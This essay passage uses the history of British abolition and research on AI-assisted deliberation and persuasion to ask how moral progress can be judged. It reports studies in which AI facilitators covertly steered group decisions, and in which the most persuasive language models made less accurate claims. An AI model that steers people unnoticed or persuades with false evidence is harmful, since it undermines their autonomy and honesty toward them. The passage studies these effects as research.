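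Drescher and Christopher Leslie Brown, another leading historian of abolition, both reject Williams's explanation, but they disagree about how much depended on chance. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, emphasises the American Revolution. Before it, nearly everyone with power in the empire benefited from keeping quiet about slavery. Once Britain and the colonies had quarrelled, Americans blamed British slave merchants, the British blamed American planters, and slavery became a political issue. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Brown called the changes that followed "very unlikely", but in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he says only that they were not inevitable.

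Drescher gives more weight to older and broader causes. According to a review of his book *Abolition* in the Claremont Review of Books, he traces the idea that freedom is humanity's normal condition to north-western Europe around 1500. He thought an empire that refused to allow slavery at home but profited from it abroad could not "remain in equilibrium". The review ranks the Somerset decision of 1772, which stopped masters from taking slaves back out of England, above the whole American Revolution for its effect on slavery in the English-speaking world. In *Capitalism and antislavery*, Drescher (1986) also stresses that ordinary people, including working men and women, played a decisive part. He estimated that a fifth of British men over 15 signed petitions against slavery in 1833.

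If Drescher is right, a society that keeps a public ideal of freedom and the right to petition has a good chance of correcting an error like this one, but if Brown is right, it also needs luck. Suppose each generation has a 10% chance of a political crisis that could start such a campaign. A society that keeps the other conditions for one generation will probably see no such crisis in that time, but one that keeps them for twenty has an 88% chance of at least one. So the more a correction depends on luck, the longer the delegates need to preserve the conditions that make it possible.

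### What each feature contributed

People had the intuition that slavery was wrong long before they did anything about it. Brown says it takes no great moral insight to see that treating a person as a thing is wrong, and that almost every moral tradition has described slavery as in some way against nature. He compares slavery to eating meat today, which he thinks people know is cruel but do anyway. Even being enslaved did not always turn people against the slave trade. Brown describes West African princes who traded in slaves, were enslaved and shipped to the Americas, and went back to trading slaves when they got home.

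Intuition mattered more once campaigners had made slavery visible. In 1787, they drew a plan of the slave ship *Brookes* showing 454 people packed into the hold. Thomas Clarkson, a campaign leader, wrote that the plan made "an instantaneous impression of horror upon all who saw it". By then, Brown thinks, people had also come to value strong feeling rather than seeing it as something to control.

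The demand for consistency also helped turn people against slavery. Quakers believed in peace, simplicity and humility, and some of them pointed out that slavery required violence, produced great wealth and encouraged pride. But people can live with a contradiction for a long time. John Locke defended natural freedom in his *Two Treatises of Government* and wrote slavery into a constitution for the colony of Carolina. People can also resolve the contradiction by justifying slavery instead of rejecting it. Aristotle decided that some people were slaves by nature, and later lawyers claimed that slaves were prisoners from just wars whose captors had spared their lives. Consistency worked against slavery only after the middle of the eighteenth century, when critics had made the lawyers' claim look ridiculous.

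Dissent seems to have contributed the most to the Quakers' turn against slavery. Quakers had no priests who could forbid an opinion, so a few members could go on objecting for decades. By the 1770s, they had won, and Quakers who kept slaves could no longer be members. Brown points out that this happened in places like Pennsylvania, where slaves were never more than a fifth of the population. On Barbados, where the whole economy depended on slavery, other Quakers quickly silenced the objectors.

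The case for leisure is much weaker. When the interviewer suggested that growing wealth, education and economic slack had given people room to act on their values, Brown rejected the idea. Rome was rich and held vast numbers of slaves, and the wealthiest nations in eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery. Planters had plenty of leisure because enslaved people did their work.

*Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) suggests that industrialisation may have mattered instead. Figueroa and Fouka collected about 12,000 petitions against slavery and the slave trade from 1788 to 1833, and found that parishes sent more of them as they industrialised. Among members of Parliament, about 30% of those with merchant interests had links to slave ownership, compared with 15% of the gentry, 7% of those with noble titles, and only one manufacturer. Manufacturers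 were also the group most likely to vote against slavery. Money was only part of the reason, since few nobles had links to slavery either, yet they were no keener on abolition than merchants were. Manufacturers also used more language about fairness and harm in their speeches, even on other subjects.

The abolitionists who mattered most could object without being ruined. This supports the idea that people correct an error more readily when they have that kind of slack, but not the broader claim that free time makes people better.

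Diversity both helped and hindered the campaign against slavery. Quakers could start the campaign because they were different from their neighbours. But slavery had also survived because Britons accepted that the colonies followed different rules, and colonists resented any interference from London. Ending slavery meant making the world more uniform. Brown thinks no country abolished it without Britain's example or pressure, and for decades the British navy stopped other nations' slave ships by force.

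The delegates' list omits some of what helped. Enslaved people had always resisted, and in Haiti they overthrew the richest slave colony in the Americas. Clarkson's desire to make a name for himself also helped. Brown says the British campaigners were sympathetic, but none of them really asked enslaved people what they wanted. A committee looking for its worst mistake in 1750 could have started by asking them.

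### How drift can look like progress

This method has a serious flaw, which is that people grade the past by their own values. Suppose a society has opinions on 100 yes-or-no moral questions, and each generation has a 5% chance of switching its answer to any of them, purely at random. The average share of questions on which people t generations ago agreed with people today is:

agreement = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ᵗ

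Twenty generations ago, people agreed with today's views on 56% of the questions. Ten generations ago it was 67%, five generations ago 80%, and one generation ago 95%. A historian would see steady progress towards the truth, although nobody has learned anything. Historians in any other generation would see the same progress towards their own generation's views.

The delegates would have better evidence of progress if societies had reached the same conclusion independently. Abolition fails this test if Brown is right about Britain's influence. It does better on a second test, whether the people supposedly in the wrong already had some reason to think they were. Slaveholders kept inventing justifications for slavery, and Brown takes this as a sign that they felt it needed justifying. By that standard, the case for calling abolition progress is much stronger than it is for many other changes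 modern people approve of.

A fair test would also include failures. Drescher's *Abolition* ends with the Soviet labour camps and Nazi Germany's slave labour, which came after nearly every government had renounced slavery. Germany had an educated population and a long tradition of moral philosophy. The delegates would learn more from asking why neither prevented the return to slave labour than from adding another success to the list.

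### Nine centuries of text

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure moral change with language models. For *ProgressGym*, they gathered texts written between 1221 and 2022 and trained two models, one small and one large, on the writing of each century. The 18 models stand in for people of their time. The researchers asked each model 5,104 questions and scored its answers on 19 dimensions of morality and worldview to calculate how close any two models' values were.

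They then set three tasks for an AI that learns from these stand-ins, one century at a time:

- In the first, the AI has to match the values of the current century.
- In the second, it has to anticipate the values of later centuries.
- In the third, the stand-in also learns from the AI. The score depends on how close the stand-in's values come to those of later centuries, so an AI that holds people back does badly.

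Qiu and colleagues compared an AI that was simply retrained on each century's preferences with AIs that projected past changes forward. They ran three tasks, each with two standard ways of training a model on preferences. Retraining did best in three of the six comparisons, and the more complex of two forecasting methods did best in the other three. On the task about anticipating the future, the complex method scored 29.5 and retraining 23.3 with one way of training, but with the other they scored 30.1 and 31.7. In one comparison, the forecasting methods damaged the AI so badly that the researchers could not score it.

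Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. Nearly all the texts are in English, and they found that the stand-ins reflected historical trends only to a limited extent. That is not surprising, because each one started as Llama 3, which had already been trained on an enormous amount of modern writing. This training makes the stand-ins unreliable evidence of how people thought in earlier centuries.

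A deeper problem with the scoring is that the second and third tasks reward an AI for being close to later values, whatever those are, even though the researchers tried to avoid assuming which direction moral progress takes. In their texts, religion peaks in the sixteenth century and falls sharply after the seventeenth. An AI that predicted this would score well, although a sixteenth-century bishop would have considered the fall a catastrophe. Even if values had only drifted at random, an AI would score well for predicting where they went, as if the drift were progress.

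The third task has proved the most useful idea. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero studied the same loop, in which people influence an AI that influences them, when they modelled societies that use AI frequently. Researchers don't have to decide whether a moral change is good to look for signs that the loop is slowing it.

### Does talking it over help?

Researchers can repeat an experiment, unlike a historical event. In 2019, an event called America in One Room brought together more than 500 registered voters from across the United States for a long weekend to discuss five issues, including immigration and health care. They read balanced briefings, talked in small groups and questioned experts. Compared with a control group, participating Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on many policies and came to dislike each other less.

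Bringing hundreds of people to one place is expensive. Tessler and colleagues tested a cheaper method in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write down their opinion, and an AI drafts a statement that all of them might accept. The members then criticise the draft, and the AI revises it. In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views often moved closer together.

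Newer trials give reasons for caution. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) describes two studies with 879 people, who met online in groups of three to divide real money among charities. The first compared three leading models as facilitators, and the second compared several styles of facilitation with none. People felt the AI had improved the process, but it had measurably steered their decisions, and the quieter members spoke no more than before. So the delegates can't rely on participants to notice when an AI is influencing the result.

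An AI that looks for common ground may also lose the views that matter most. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports using AI in this way, but warns that minority views are often underrepresented in both models' training data and the summaries they write. A statement that most Britons could have accepted in 1750 would not have mentioned the Quakers' objection to slavery. Tessler and colleagues found that their most successful statements did include dissenting voices, but dissenters have to take part for this to happen. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a survey of 1,850 Germans, which found that people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI was helping to run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI.

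Other proposals would give AI a smaller or larger role than this. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that a human facilitator could edit the AI's drafts before the group sees them, or that an AI could help people find sources for their claims. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents deliberate for people who are absent, starting from each person's views. That would let millions take part. But a change in an agent's position doesn't change the mind of the person it represents, just as someone who never saw the plan of the *Brookes* would not have felt what Clarkson's readers felt.

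### A changed mind may not be a better one

Both deliberation and propaganda change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They told each model which position to argue for. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the most persuasive ordinary model, a version of GPT-4o, moved opinions nearly 12 points towards that position on a 100-point scale. In the first of their three experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

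Models were most persuasive when told to give facts and evidence. This moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. It is sensible to respond to evidence, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so some of what looked like evidence was false.

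This doesn't take a very advanced system either. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small model write at least twelve possible replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching that of a much larger model. In 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reported that AI had also become more persuasive than skilled people.

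So if a group discusses the value of wild animals and concludes that they matter less than it had thought, the delegates have learned very little. They should repeat the discussion with other groups, using one AI that favours wild animals and another that favours their removal. If people adopt the position their AI favours, their conclusions reflect its influence and aren't evidence about the value of animals. If they reach similar conclusions with either AI, still hold them after hearing the best reply, and can support them with claims that turn out to be true, the change deserves more weight.

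### A trial of slack

The delegates could test one of the six features directly. The history of abolition suggests that people correct an error more readily when they can bear the loss, and the delegates already had reason to think that protection from rivals matters more than leisure. The studies of bacteria and companies did not measure moral correction, but a trial like the following could.

Researchers could recruit 180 groups of six people and give each group £500 a month for a year to distribute to neighbours in need. Half the groups, chosen at random, would get time, with each member having half a day off work a week at full pay. Half, again chosen at random, would get security, with their whole budget guaranteed. The others would compete, and every three months the groups that paid out most slowly would lose a fifth of their budget to the fastest. A quarter of the groups would have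 both time and security, and a quarter would have neither. The grants would cost about £1.1 million and, if wages average £30,000, the time off would cost about £1.6 million.

The researchers also hide a fault in the procedure. The software skips every application that arrives on paper, and most of these come from old people. Anyone who compares the letters with the list of cases can find the fault, but reading the letters takes hours and delays the payments. The researchers themselves later pay the applicants who were skipped, so that the trial leaves nobody worse off.

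Before the experiment starts, members answer a long questionnaire. One question is whether a charity may ignore people because their applications are awkward to deal with. The researchers can then judge those who say no by the standard they set for themselves, without imposing other values on them. The main outcome measure, which the researchers publish in advance, is whether a group starts considering the paper applications within the year. They also record whether anyone noticed the fault and left it alone, because Brown thinks failing to act on a wrong is usually a larger obstacle than failing to see it.

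Suppose 25% of the competing groups correct the fault, and security would raise this to 45%. The researchers need about 85 groups on each side of the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, and they have 90. That is also enough to detect an equally large effect of time. The researchers would need many more groups to find out whether time and security work only in combination.

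Several results would count against slack. If 30% of both the secure and the competing groups corrected the fault, the researchers could rule out a benefit of more than about 13 percentage points, but not a smaller one. If the competing groups did better, perhaps because they watched their records more closely, slack would look harmful. If time helped but security did not, the delegates would have been wrong to think protection from rivals matters more than leisure.

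Even a good result would leave much unresolved. The trial lasts only a year, while competition might erode a custom over thousands of generations, and six neighbours are not much like a society of AI systems. The trial also can't test whether slack is good in itself, since that wouldn't depend on whether anyone reads the letters. Finally, it measures only how well people live up to standards they already have. A Bristol merchant in 1750 could have done well in it, spotting the fault in the first week and spending his evenings reading old people's letters, while still investing in slave ships.
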